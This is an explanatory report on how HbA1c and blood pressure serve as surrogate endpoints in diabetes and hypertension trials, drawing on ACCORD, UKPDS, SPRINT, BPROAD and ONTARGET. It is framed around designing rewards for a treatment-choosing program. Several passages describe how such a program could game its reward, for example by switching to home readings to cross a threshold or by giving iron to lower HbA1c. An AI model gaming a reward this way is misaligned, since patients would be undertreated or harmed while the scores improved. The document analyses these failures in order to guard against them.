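Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives the real example of a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it on that basis because people with more of these beats were more likely to die of heart disease, but later trials found that the drug raised the risk of cardiac death.

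Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe three ways the paradox can arise. The drug may harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the table. Something else, such as years of undiagnosed diabetes, may raise both the reading and the risk of death, so that lowering the reading helps less than would be expected from the correlation. Or the drug may improve the surrogate in some patients and harm others. A sulfonylurea might cut HbA1c sharply in 50-year-olds, who would wait decades for the benefit, while causing falls among 85-year-olds whose readings hardly change. The average HbA1c and the average reward would both improve.

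Prentice's conditions are hard to verify. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 reporting guideline, describes them as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but the patients in each group who later reach a given HbA1c may still differ. Someone who reaches 7% on three drugs may have worse diabetes than someone who reaches it through diet. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes more generally that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it experimentally.

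A marker's validity as a surrogate also depends on the treatment, so HbA1c could be a good surrogate for one drug and a bad one for another. A learning system that chooses among seven classes of drug needs the fourth condition to hold, at least roughly, for all seven.

### Four trials of lower targets

The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) randomly assigned people with newly diagnosed diabetes to drug treatment aimed at a fasting glucose below 6 mmol/L or to treatment mainly by diet. The UKPDS Group reported the results in *Intensive blood-glucose control with sulphonylureas or insulin compared with conventional treatment* (1998). Three later trials enrolled people who had lived with diabetes for 8 to 12 years, many of whom already had heart disease: ACCORD, reported in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD Study Group, 2008); ADVANCE, reported in *Intensive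 Blood Glucose Control and Vascular Outcomes* (ADVANCE Collaborative Group, 2008); and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT), reported in *Glucose control and vascular complications in veterans with type 2 diabetes* (2009).

The figure for intensive treatment comes first in the table. A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in the two groups, and a value above 1 means more events under intensive treatment.

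| | UKPDS | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,867 | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Length | 10 years | 3.5 years, stopped early | 5 years | 5.6 years |
| HbA1c target | None; fasting glucose below 6 mmol/L, or diet | Below 6.0%, or 7.0–7.9% | 6.5% or less, or local guidelines | 1.5 points lower than the standard group |
| HbA1c reached | 7.0%, 7.9% | 6.4%, 7.5% | 6.5%, 7.3% | 6.9%, 8.4% |
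| Deaths | 6% lower risk, not significant | 257, 203 | 8.9%, 9.6%, not significant | Hazard ratio 1.07, not significant |
| Major cardiovascular events | No significant difference | 352, 371, not significant | Hazard ratio 0.94, not significant | 235, 264, not significant |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 1.0–1.8% a year, 0.7% a year | 3.1% a year, 1.0% a year | 2.7%, 1.5% over the trial | 21.2%, 9.9% over the trial |

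The last figures for VADT come from *Cardiovascular disease and glycemic control in type 2 diabetes*, a review of the trials. The trials defined severe hypoglycaemia differently, so the bottom row is safer for comparing groups within a trial than for comparing one trial with another. In every trial, the lower glucose target caused more severe hypoglycaemia.

ACCORD's patients resemble the hypothetical 72-year-old woman, since their median HbA1c at the start was 8.1%. Intensive treatment cut nonfatal heart attacks by about a quarter, as expected from their lower HbA1c. But it raised deaths from any cause by 22% (95% interval 1 to 46%) and deaths from cardiovascular causes by 35%. The safety committee recommended stopping the intensive treatment 17 months early. If the difference in deaths from any cause was real, intensive treatment caused one extra death for every 95 people treated for 3.5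 years.

Population studies that the ACCORD Study Group cited had linked each additional percentage point of HbA1c to a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. The standard group had 203 deaths. The intensive group's HbA1c was 1.1 points lower, so on that basis it should have had about 177 deaths, but it had 257. A model that learned the association from medical records and treated it as the effect of treatment would have wrongly predicted that intensive treatment would reduce deaths.

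The intensive group in ADVANCE reached nearly the same HbA1c as the intensive group in ACCORD, without extra deaths. The main benefit was a 21% reduction in new or worsening kidney disease, mostly because fewer patients had large amounts of protein in the urine, which is a laboratory measurement. Dialysis, transplant or death from kidney disease affected 0.4% of the intensive group and 0.6% of the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. The intensive group attended 31 study visits on average, compared with 11 in the standard group, and slightly more of them went into hospital for any reason (44.9% against 42.8%).

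#### Long follow-up

The UKPDS Group found 25% fewer microvascular complications in the intensive group but no clear effect on deaths or heart attacks. Within a year of the trial ending, the HbA1c gap between the groups had closed. *10-year follow-up of intensive glucose control in type 2 diabetes* (2008) nevertheless found that a difference in deaths emerged over the following decade, with 13% fewer among people originally assigned to a sulfonylurea or insulin. *Post-trial monitoring of a randomised controlled trial of intensive glycaemic control* (2024) traced participants through health service records for up to 24 years after the trial. It found 10% fewer deaths, 17% fewer heart attacks and 26% fewer cases of microvascular disease, which were absolute reductions of 2.7, 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points.

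Researchers call this lasting benefit a legacy effect. Soloway (2024), a family physician commenting on the results, cautions that the two groups may still have been treated differently after the trial, which could explain some of the gap. If the effect is real, it comes so late that a program with a discount factor of 0.9 per visit would give it almost no weight.

People who start intensive treatment later may get no lasting benefit. *Intensive Glucose Control in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Reaven, Emanuele and colleagues, 2019) followed the veterans for 15 years. The intensive group had 17% fewer major cardiovascular events while its HbA1c stayed lower than the standard group's, but this advantage ended once the two groups' HbA1c levels converged. Over the full 15 years, the intensive group had no fewer deaths (hazard ratio 1.02), and the groups' quality-of-life scores differed by less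 than two points out of 100.

### Why more patients died in ACCORD

Hypoglycaemia was an obvious possible explanation for the difference in deaths, since severe episodes were three times as common in the intensive group. Low glucose can trigger dangerous heart rhythms, and a death at night may leave no evidence of it. But the committee that classified the deaths judged only one in each group to be probably related to hypoglycaemia. In both groups, patients who had a severe episode were more likely to die than those who did not. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* notes that among patients who had one, the death rate was higher in the standard group than in the intensive group. This suggests that severe hypoglycaemia is often a sign that a patient is already frail. Alosa Health concludes that symptomatic severe episodes did not account for the difference in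 deaths. *Severe hypoglycaemia and absolute risk of cause-specific mortality*, a study of British patients, describes the wider literature since 2008 as divided on whether hypoglycaemia does long-term damage.

NEJM Journal Watch summarises a later analysis in which intensive treatment raised the risk of death only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7% during treatment. Their clinicians had kept intensifying treatment without getting the reading down. This suggests that low glucose itself did not cause the extra deaths. If it had, the patients with the lowest HbA1c should have fared worst, and they did not. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports another analysis, which identified an initial HbA1c above 8.5%, nerve damage and a history of taking aspirin as predictors of death.

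Patients were not randomly assigned to respond poorly, so these findings cannot separate the effect of the extra drugs from the severity of the disease, but they do point to a danger for a program with a threshold reward. ACCORD's intensive protocol was itself a policy, under which clinicians kept adjusting drugs until HbA1c fell below 6.0%. Clinicians changed the regimen 4.4 times a year in the intensive group and 2.0 times in the standard group. If a patient can't reach the target, a program that still assigns some value to the next attempt will also keep adjusting the drugs.

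The drugs could also have caused the deaths. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs of every class, in untested combinations. About nine in ten took rosiglitazone at some point, compared with fewer than six in ten in the standard group. The intensive group also gained an average of 3.5 kg over three years, compared with 0.4 kg in the standard group. In exploratory analyses, the investigators found no effect of rosiglitazone, other drugs or weight gain that explained the deaths. But the intensive group included few patients who had never taken rosiglitazone to compare with those who had.

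The speed of glucose lowering is another possible explanation for the deaths, because HbA1c fell by 1.4 percentage points in the first four months of intensive treatment. But the later analysis found that average HbA1c during treatment predicted death better than the size of the first-year fall did.

ACCORD's excess deaths could plausibly be due to chance. The lower end of the 95% interval for deaths was a 1% increase, and the investigators did not adjust for their many comparisons. A 2009 meta-analysis cited by Alosa Health pooled all four trials, with 27,049 patients, and found no significant effect on deaths, but 15% fewer heart attacks and about two and a half times as much severe hypoglycaemia. VADT is too small to settle the matter, since its interval for deaths runs from 19% fewer to 42% more and so includes ACCORD's result. ADVANCE's interval runs from 17% fewer to 6% more and excludes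 it. An NHS summary of *The Effects of Intensive Glycemic Control on Clinical Outcomes* adds that ADVANCE's results did not depend on patients' initial HbA1c or cardiovascular risk, which makes it harder to attribute the difference between the trials to sicker patients in ACCORD. The excess deaths were due either to something about how ACCORD lowered glucose or to chance.

### The same HbA1c by different drugs

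UKPDS provided some evidence that the choice of drug matters as well as the HbA1c it achieves. The trial's three main drugs, chlorpropamide, glibenclamide and insulin, produced the same HbA1c and similar rates of complications, but major hypoglycaemia affected 1.0%, 1.4% and 1.8% of patients a year respectively. Metformin, given to overweight patients, seemed to do better than its effect on glucose would suggest. Over follow-up of up to 24 years, it reduced deaths by 20% and heart attacks by 31%, but did not significantly reduce microvascular disease. This is almost the reverse of the pattern HbA1c is supposed to predict, though only 342 people started on metformin, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

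Regulators approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowers HbA1c, but it became the best-known warning that a drug with this effect might still harm patients. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and reported 43% higher odds of a heart attack with the drug, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The result rested on 86 heart attacks among people taking rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups, mostly in short trials not designed to count them. Critics argued that a few more or fewer heart attacks could overturn the result.

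RECORD, a trial of 4,447 people designed to test rosiglitazone's cardiovascular safety, found almost identical numbers of cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays with and without the drug. It estimated 14% more heart attacks with rosiglitazone, but the confidence interval ran from 20% fewer to 63% more, too wide to show whether the drug raised or lowered the risk. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking the drug, which may have affected how they reported events. European regulators suspended rosiglitazone in 2010, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted it. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after an independent group had re-examined RECORD's data, but the dispute over heart attacks was never clearly resolved. RECORD did find twice as much heart failure among people taking rosiglitazone, even though the drug lowered their HbA1c.

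Saxagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor, had a similar but smaller problem. In SAVOR-TIMI 53, a trial of 16,492 people, it did not change the combined rate of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. But 3.5% of the people taking it went into hospital with heart failure over about two years, compared with 2.8% on placebo. HbA1c was slightly lower on the drug, at 7.7% against 7.9%.

HbA1c understates the benefit of SGLT-2 inhibitors. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin cut deaths from 8.3% to 5.7%, a relative reduction of about 31%. It lowered HbA1c by little more than half a point at first and by about 0.3 points towards the end. If deaths fall by 12 to 14% per point, a half-point difference should reduce them by only about 6%. DAPA-HF tested dapagliflozin, another SGLT-2 inhibitor, in 4,744 people with heart failure, more than half of whom did not have diabetes. Dapagliflozin cut worsening heart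 failure and cardiovascular death by about a quarter, and it worked as well in people without diabetes, who had no high glucose to correct. The benefit must come largely from effects other than lowering glucose, perhaps those on the kidneys and on fluid balance.

In *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022) plotted drugs' effects on deaths against their effects on HbA1c for 346 comparisons from 205 trials. If HbA1c were a perfect surrogate, the points would lie on a sloping line through zero, so that a drug with no effect on HbA1c would have no effect on deaths. They found no correlation between the two effects and concluded that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for mortality.

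Despite the number of trials, the data on deaths are limited. Half the trials lasted 26 weeks or less, and only 361 of about 122,000 participants died. The slope on the relative scale implies 12% fewer deaths for each percentage-point reduction in HbA1c, with an interval from 26% fewer to 4% more. That estimate matches the population studies, but the interval also includes no effect. The analysis therefore can't establish whether HbA1c predicts deaths.

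Baechle and colleagues also discuss a contrary meta-analysis, which used only large cardiovascular trials and found a correlation of 0.88 between the fall in HbA1c and the fall in major cardiac events. They object that these trials let doctors add other glucose-lowering drugs in both groups, which makes it unclear how much of the HbA1c difference was due to the drug being tested. A high correlation could also arise without any benefit from lowering glucose, if the drugs that lower HbA1c most also protect the heart by other means. The correlation would then not hold for a new drug without those other effects.

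### The regulators' response

Baechle and colleagues report that all 26 diabetes trials that led to FDA approval between 2003 and 2012 used HbA1c as their main measure of benefit. After the rosiglitazone dispute, researchers proposed adding cardiovascular trials. The medical news site NATAP describes one such plan from 2008, with a trial before approval and a longer, larger one afterwards.

The FDA adopted a version of this in December 2008. Manufacturers could still use HbA1c to show that a drug worked, but they also had to show that any increase in cardiovascular risk was limited. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company had to run a further trial to bring it below 1.3. Nissen and Wolski's interval for rosiglitazone had an upper end of 1.98, so it would have failed the first test.

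This rule works roughly like a penalty that a designer adds to a reward for one known harm. It could detect only harms included in its combined measure, which left out hospital stays for heart failure. Saxagliptin therefore passed easily, with an upper limit of 1.12, and the investigators found that it increased these stays only because they counted them separately. The rule also had an unplanned benefit, because the large trials it required showed that SGLT-2 inhibitors and several GLP-1 drugs prevent deaths or cardiovascular events.

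In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance because the completed trials had not found the rise in heart attacks and strokes that had prompted it. In a draft replacement, the FDA asks for broader safety data instead of a fixed limit on cardiovascular risk, including at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug and minimum numbers of participants who are over 65 or have kidney or heart disease. A reduction in HbA1c is still the usual proof of benefit.

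### What the number hides

HbA1c does not show swings in glucose, and Alosa Health argues that large swings contribute directly to complications. It cites the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which compared intensive and standard treatment in 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes. It says that factors other than HbA1c and the duration of diabetes explain nearly 90% of the difference in eye damage between the two groups.

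That appears to misread the result. In a 2008 reanalysis by the trial's statisticians, HbA1c and duration explained only about 11% of the variation in risk among individual patients, but HbA1c explained virtually all of the difference between the treatment groups. HbA1c therefore comes close to meeting Prentice's fourth condition for eye damage in type 1 diabetes. Hypoglycaemia is a stronger argument against using HbA1c as a measure of glucose swings, because it harms people when it happens, whatever its later effect on their eyes.

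Some errors in HbA1c come from the red blood cells. Red cells usually live about 120 days, and anything that shortens their life lowers HbA1c roughly in proportion, even if glucose stays the same. If the 72-year-old woman's red cells lasted a tenth less than average, her reading would be about 7.3% instead of 8.1%, and she would meet a goal of 7.5% without any treatment.

Bleeding, some inherited anaemias and the drugs that stimulate red cell production in kidney disease all lower HbA1c in this way. Iron deficiency tends to raise it, because older cells stay in circulation. Giving iron to a deficient patient can therefore lower HbA1c without changing glucose. The iron may well help the patient by treating the deficiency, but a program that can choose to give iron would be rewarded as if it had improved diabetes control.

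Inherited traits can cause errors in HbA1c that treatment does not correct. Among African Americans, people who carry one copy of the sickle cell gene have an HbA1c about 0.3 percentage points lower than others with similar glucose. A variant of the gene for the enzyme G6PD, common in people of African descent, lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 points in men who carry it. A man with this variant and a reading of 6.9% may have the same glucose as someone without it whose reading is 7.7%. A program with a 7% threshold would count his diabetes as controlled, and a policy trained this way would systematically undertreat patients like him. Some laboratory methods also give wrong HbA1c readings for people with abnormal haemoglobins. When HbA1c disagrees with a patient's finger-prick tests, clinicians can rely on glucose measurements instead, but a program can do so only if its designer has included them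 in the record.

### Targets by age and frailty

In response to the trials, guideline writers have set different targets for different patients. Alosa Health's guide, issued for use from January 2026, raises the usual HbA1c goal of 7% to as high as 8.5% as patients get older and frailer, and lowers it to below 6.5% for younger people with a new diagnosis and no heart disease. For the first ten years of diabetes, Alosa Health considers it reasonable to aim for the lowest HbA1c a patient can reach without hypoglycaemia.

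The American Diabetes Association's recent standards define the categories by what a patient can do as well as by diagnosis. An older person with three or more chronic illnesses, mild to moderate cognitive impairment, or difficulty with two or more tasks such as shopping and managing money belongs in the group with a goal below 8%. For people in the poorest health, including those in long-term care, the standards advise clinicians not to rely on HbA1c, but to avoid hypoglycaemia and keep glucose low enough to prevent symptoms such as thirst and frequent urination. A reward for these patients would have to use different measurements, because HbA1c does not measure hypoglycaemia or symptoms, even with a looser threshold.

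All these targets are upper limits. An 85-year-old man who takes insulin and has an HbA1c of 6.2% meets all of them, but he is probably overtreated, as many older patients are in ordinary practice. To score him correctly, a reward needs a lower limit that applies to people on drugs that can cause hypoglycaemia, but not to people who reach 6.2% on diet or metformin.

Guidelines no longer use HbA1c to decide who should receive certain drugs. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* reports that the American Diabetes Association now recommends GLP-1 drugs or tirzepatide-type drugs for people with type 2 diabetes, obesity and one common form of heart failure, whatever their HbA1c. A reward based only on HbA1c would not favour following that advice in a patient whose reading is already 6.8%.

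### Where lowering HbA1c prevents harm

In trials, HbA1c has been a good guide to the risk of microvascular disease. In UKPDS, each point lower was associated with 37% fewer complications, which suggests that the 0.9-point gap between the randomised groups should have produced about 34% fewer. The trial found 25% fewer, with a confidence interval from 7 to 40%. The effect is larger in people with type 1 diabetes. In the DCCT, keeping HbA1c about two points lower cut the risk of developing eye damage by 76%. Intensive treatment helped patients' eyes even in ACCORD, where a substudy found that retinal damage progressed over four years in 7.3% of the intensive group and 10.4% of the standard group.

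HbA1c is also a reasonably good surrogate for heart attacks. The association predicts 14% fewer heart attacks for each percentage point reduction in HbA1c, and the pooled trials found 15% fewer with a difference of roughly one point between treatment groups. The trials did not reduce deaths as the association predicts, apart from a late benefit in people whom UKPDS treated from diagnosis.

How much a patient gains from lowering HbA1c depends on the starting level. If each one-point drop cuts risk by 37%, a patient who starts at 10% removes 37% of the original risk by reaching 9%, another 23% by reaching 8%, and 15% more by reaching 7%. A reward that gives equal credit for every point therefore overvalues the last one, which usually requires the most drugs and causes the most hypoglycaemia.

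According to NHS Scotland's summary of the UKPDS results, intensive treatment prevented one microvascular complication for every 36 people treated for ten years. At the trial's yearly rates, those 360 patient-years of treatment would also cause about one more episode of major hypoglycaemia than diet if the drug was chlorpropamide, two or three more if it was glibenclamide, and four more if it was insulin. A person of 54 might accept any of these risks to protect their eyes and kidneys. The woman of 72 would face the risk of hypoglycaemia from the first month but might wait ten years for the benefit.

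Newer drugs could make low glucose targets safer, because SGLT-2 inhibitors and GLP-1 drugs seldom cause hypoglycaemia on their own. All four trials began before these drugs were available. No trial of ACCORD's size has since compared a low target with a higher one using mainly these drugs, so it remains unknown whether an HbA1c of 6.4% is itself harmful in people like ACCORD's patients or whether the harm came from the treatment used to reach it.

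## Randomised trials of blood pressure targets

Trials of lower blood pressure targets had better results than trials of lower glucose targets. In four of the five best-known blood pressure trials, patients assigned the lower target had fewer cardiovascular events, and in two of those four, fewer of them also died. Systolic blood pressure is therefore a safer measurement to reward than HbA1c. But in some trials that compared drugs, patients on one drug had worse outcomes than patients on another, even though their blood pressure was equal or better.

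### Five trials

SPRINT, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial, ran in the United States and excluded people with diabetes. The ACCORD investigators tested blood pressure targets in 4,733 participants from their glucose trial. STEP, ESPRIT and BPROAD all ran in China. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) reported BPROAD, which enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes. In all five trials, patients and their doctors knew which target the patient had been assigned.

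The figure for the lower target comes first in each cell, and hazard ratios below 1 favour it.

| | SPRINT | ACCORD | STEP | ESPRIT | BPROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,361 at high cardiovascular risk | 4,733 with type 2 diabetes | 8,511 aged 60 to 80 | 11,255 at high risk, 39% with diabetes | 12,821 with type 2 diabetes |
| Length | 3.3 years, stopped early | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 3.4 years | 4.2 years |
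| SBP targets (mmHg) | Below 120, below 140 | Below 120, below 140 | 110–129, 130–149 | Below 120, below 140 | Below 120, below 140 |
| SBP reached | 121.4, 136.2 | 119.3, 133.5 | 127.5, 135.3 | 119.1, 134.8 | 121.6, 133.2 |
| Major cardiovascular events, hazard ratio | 0.75 (0.64–0.89) | 0.88 (0.73–1.06) | 0.74 (0.60–0.92) | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) | 0.79 (0.69–0.90) |
| Deaths from any cause, hazard ratio | 0.73 (0.60–0.90) | 1.07 (0.85–1.35) | 1.11 (0.78–1.56) | 0.79 (0.64–0.97) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) |
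| Main excess harm | Acute kidney injury: 4.1%, 2.5% | Serious events due to the drugs: 3.3%, 1.3% | Low blood pressure: 3.4%, 2.6% | Fainting: 0.4%, 0.1% | High potassium: 2.8%, 2.0% |

SPRINT had the most striking result. Treating 90 people to the lower target for 3.3 years prevented one death and took about one extra drug per patient. In the standard group, where the target was under 140 mmHg, clinicians cut the dose if SBP fell below 130 at one visit or below 135 at two in a row. The trial therefore compared average pressures of roughly 121 and 135 mmHg, and it left open whether a patient who is comfortable at 128 would benefit from going lower. Anyone who designs a reward that increases with every mmHg of reduction is assuming that she would.

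### Why SPRINT and ACCORD seemed to disagree

ACCORD, published in 2010, found no significant reduction in its main outcome. An American guideline panel then recommended a target of below 140 for people with type 2 diabetes. When SPRINT reported a clear benefit in 2015, it looked as if diabetes cancelled the advantage of a lower pressure.

The ACCORD and SPRINT results for cardiovascular events are compatible. ACCORD's confidence interval runs from 27% fewer events to 6% more, which includes SPRINT's 25% reduction. The ACCORD investigators had expected 4% of the standard group to have an event each year, but only about 2.1% did, so the trial had too few events to detect a moderate benefit. Its main outcome also left out heart failure, which was part of SPRINT's main outcome and fell by 38% in that trial. If the true effects were equal, a gap at least this large between the two main results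 would occur by chance about one time in five.

The gap in deaths is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about one time in 70. This is still weak evidence, because nobody planned the comparison in advance. One possible explanation is the glucose trial running alongside. The lower SBP target reduced major cardiovascular events by 26% among ACCORD patients with the ordinary glucose target, but made no difference among those with the intensive glucose target. However, the evidence that the two treatments interfered with each other was not conclusive (P = 0.08).

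BPROAD avoided both problems. It had nearly three times as many patients as ACCORD's blood pressure trial, its investigators had predicted the event rate almost exactly, and doctors managed glucose in the ordinary way, with an average HbA1c of 7.6% in both groups. The lower target prevented one major cardiovascular event for every 65 people treated. Most of the benefit came from preventing strokes, which 284 people had in the intensive group and 356 in the standard group. EBSCO's *Driving Blood Pressure Targets Down the BPROAD (Again)* criticises the result as a small reduction in nonfatal stroke inside an inflated composite outcome. That seems too harsh, because a nonfatal stroke can leave someone unable to speak or walk. Its criticism is stronger on deaths. Combining ACCORD and BPROAD, weighted by precision, gives a hazard ratio for death of 1.00, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.17. In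 people with type 2 diabetes, a lower target prevents strokes, but these two trials give no sign that it lengthens life within four or five years.

*OPTIMAL-DIABETES Tests SBP Below 120 in Type 2 Diabetes* (Bellini, 2026) describes a sixth trial, reported in November 2026, of 9,476 Brazilian patients whose SBP averaged 121.8 mmHg with the lower target and 135.4 with the higher one. The lower target reduced major cardiovascular events by 10%, but the interval ran from 23% fewer to 6% more. Like ACCORD's, this result isn't significant but is consistent with BPROAD's. The investigators pooled the three diabetes trials and found 16% fewer events. *AHA 2026* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in a parallel trial, OPTIMAL-STROKE, the same lower target clearly reduced events among 4,368 people who had already had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack. Patients may therefore gain most where strokes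 are most likely. That would also fit BPROAD's result, since stroke is the most common cardiovascular disease in China.

### Current targets

The 2025 American guideline recommends a blood pressure below 130/80 mmHg and encourages a systolic pressure below 120 for people at increased cardiovascular risk. It recommends that clinicians decide case by case for people who live in institutions, have a short life expectancy or are pregnant. Bellini expects OPTIMAL-DIABETES to make guideline committees more selective about whom they advise to aim for below 120.

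*Intensive blood pressure control in type 2 diabetes*, a meta-analysis, notes that the American guideline and the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline both set a systolic target below 130 mmHg for people with type 2 diabetes. The European guideline recommends 120 to 129 mmHg for most adults who tolerate treatment, and a pressure as low as reasonably achievable for those who don't. It allows looser targets for people aged 85 or over and for those who are frail, feel faint on standing or have a short life expectancy. NICE, the English guideline body, sets higher limits. According to Diabetes on the Net, it recommends a clinic pressure below 140/90 for people under 80 and below 150/90 from 80 onwards. It recommends 130/80 only for people with kidney disease who lose a lot of protein in their urine.

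If the hypothetical 72-year-old woman reached 134 mmHg on a calcium channel blocker, a threshold reward built on the English target would score her treatment as a success, while one built on the American or European target would score it as a failure and favour adding a second drug. The committees had largely the same trial evidence but disagreed about how much treatment a moderate benefit justifies.

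### How staff take the reading

In SPRINT, patients sat quietly for five minutes before an automatic device took three readings, which staff averaged. At some clinics the patients were alone in the room, which removes the rise in pressure many people have when a doctor or nurse is present. Fewer than half of the patients were alone throughout, and the lower target seemed to work equally well whether or not they were alone.

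Ordinary clinics measure blood pressure less carefully. A nurse may take one reading while the patient is talking or has just walked in. In 2019, Roerecke and colleagues pooled studies comparing routine clinic readings with automated, unattended ones. Among people whose automated reading was 130 mmHg or more, the routine reading was on average 14.5 mmHg higher. So the woman's 148 mmHg might be about 134 if measured by the automated method.

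Drawz and colleagues (2020) compared SPRINT's blood pressure readings with those in the same patients' ordinary medical records. The records were on average 7.3 mmHg higher in the intensive group and 4.6 mmHg higher in the standard group. A program that learns from such records and aims for 120 mmHg would therefore aim for about 113 mmHg by SPRINT's method, well below the average reached in any of these trials. The international kidney guideline, KDIGO, recommends a systolic target below 120 mmHg but warns that applying this target to readings taken without the standard procedure is potentially hazardous.

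Home readings also differ from clinic readings. American guidelines treat a clinic pressure of 140 mmHg as equivalent to about 135 at home, although at 130 the two are roughly equal. The difference also varies between patients, and some have high pressure only in the clinic. BPROAD's staff relied on home readings during Covid-19 lockdowns, but this did little harm to the comparison because they did so equally in both groups. Medical records lack this balance. If doctors tend to give patients a home monitor when they start a new drug, a program will attribute the effect of changing methods to the drug. If the program can choose the method itself, it can replace a clinic reading of 142 with a home reading of 137 and receive the reward for getting below 140 without any treatment.

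### Equal pressure, unequal outcomes

The trials of blood pressure targets let doctors combine several drugs, so they show the effects of lowering blood pressure by the usual means. Other trials compared particular drugs, and in three of them differences in patients' outcomes did not match differences in their blood pressure.

ALLHAT enrolled more than 42,000 people aged 55 or over with hypertension and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. In 2000, its investigators stopped the arm in which 9,067 people took doxazosin, an alpha blocker that relaxes the blood vessels. They developed heart failure twice as often as people on the diuretic chlorthalidone (8.1% against 4.5% over four years) and had 19% more strokes. Deaths and heart attacks were about the same. SBP was only 2 to 3 mmHg higher on doxazosin, far too little to explain a doubling of heart failure. Some critics replied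 that many patients had been taking a diuretic before the trial, and that stopping it might have unmasked heart failure they already had, but even so, the difference in heart failure was due to the choice of drug.

LIFE compared losartan, an angiotensin receptor blocker, with atenolol, a beta blocker that slows the heart, in 9,193 people with hypertension and a thickened heart muscle. SBP fell by 30.2 mmHg on losartan and 29.1 on atenolol. Yet the losartan group had 25% fewer strokes, and among the 1,195 patients with diabetes it had 39% fewer deaths. One explanation is that atenolol lowers pressure in the aorta, which the brain and heart are exposed to, less than it lowers pressure in the arm, where a cuff measures it. If so, a reward based on cuff readings would miss this difference between the drugs.

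ONTARGET poses the biggest problem of the three trials for a reward based on SBP, because the treatment that lowered SBP more was worse for patients. It compared ramipril (an ACE inhibitor), telmisartan (an angiotensin receptor blocker) and the two together in 25,620 people with vascular disease or high-risk diabetes. People on both drugs had an SBP 2.4 mmHg lower than those on ramipril alone, but about the same rate of cardiovascular events (16.3% against 16.5%). Slightly more of them died (12.5% against 11.8%), though that difference could be due to chance. More of them had kidney problems (13.5% against 10.2%), and more stopped treatment because of symptoms of low blood pressure (4.8% against 1.7%). The combination also reduced protein in the urine, a common marker of kidney damage, yet more patients on it needed dialysis, had their creatinine double, or died.

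A program rewarded only for SBP would choose the combination in ONTARGET. In ALLHAT and LIFE it would rank the drugs correctly, but by so little that the ranking could easily reverse. Given the spread of readings in Zheng and colleagues' records, reliably detecting a 1.1 mmHg difference between two drugs from one reading per patient would require roughly 2,800 patients on each drug, even if doctors had assigned the drugs at random. A threshold reward would barely reflect the difference. The program would then pick whichever drug happened to do better in its data, or whichever worked faster, regardless of strokes or heart failure.

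Adding HbA1c to the reward may not help. In ALLHAT, 11.6% of people who started without diabetes and took chlorthalidone had diabetic glucose levels after four years, compared with 8.1% of those who took the ACE inhibitor lisinopril. A combined reward would score chlorthalidone lower for that, although patients taking it had less heart failure and fewer strokes during the trial than those taking lisinopril.

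Designers can deal with these cases by restricting the program's choices, as Sun and colleagues did with guideline rules. Current guidelines advise against combining an ACE inhibitor with an angiotensin receptor blocker, and they no longer favour doxazosin or atenolol as a first drug. But such rules exist only because researchers counted strokes, heart failure and deaths in large trials, so they offer no protection against a new drug or an untested combination.

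### Harms, frailty and very old age

In SPRINT, for every 1,000 people treated to the lower target for 3.3 years, about 16 fewer had a major cardiovascular event and 12 fewer died. About 9 more had a serious episode of low blood pressure, 6 more had a serious fainting episode, and 16 more had acute kidney injury. Injurious falls were equally common in both groups, and a drop in pressure on standing was slightly less common with the lower target. Most people would accept these harms for the benefits, but an SBP reward includes neither.

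The effect of intensive treatment on the kidneys is difficult to interpret. Among SPRINT patients who started with healthy kidneys, 3.8% of the intensive group lost at least 30% of their filtration rate, ending below 60, compared with 1.1% of the standard group. The investigators suspected that lower pressure and the drugs had reversibly changed blood flow through the kidney. *Intensive BP Control Cuts CV Risk Regardless of CKD Status* (Halpern, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 27 trials that supports this explanation, since intensive treatment caused more lasting declines in filtration but did not increase kidney failure. A penalty for falling filtration might therefore discourage useful treatment, because filtration, like blood pressure, is only a stand-in for patient outcomes. In OPTIMAL-DIABETES, however, 5.7% of the intensive group had a kidney event, compared with 3.7% of the standard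 group, so it remains uncertain whether intensive treatment harms the kidneys of people with diabetes.

Old age alone is not a reason to avoid the lower target. SPRINT included 2,636 people aged 75 or over, and *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults* reports that the lower target reduced their major cardiovascular events by 34% and their deaths by 33%, slightly more than in the trial as a whole. But these people were well enough to attend a clinic every three months, and SPRINT enrolled no nursing home residents. There is hardly any evidence for people of this age with diabetes. The 177 BPROAD patients aged 80 or over had 20 events between them, and the confidence interval for the effect of the lower target runs from 71% fewer events to 86% more.

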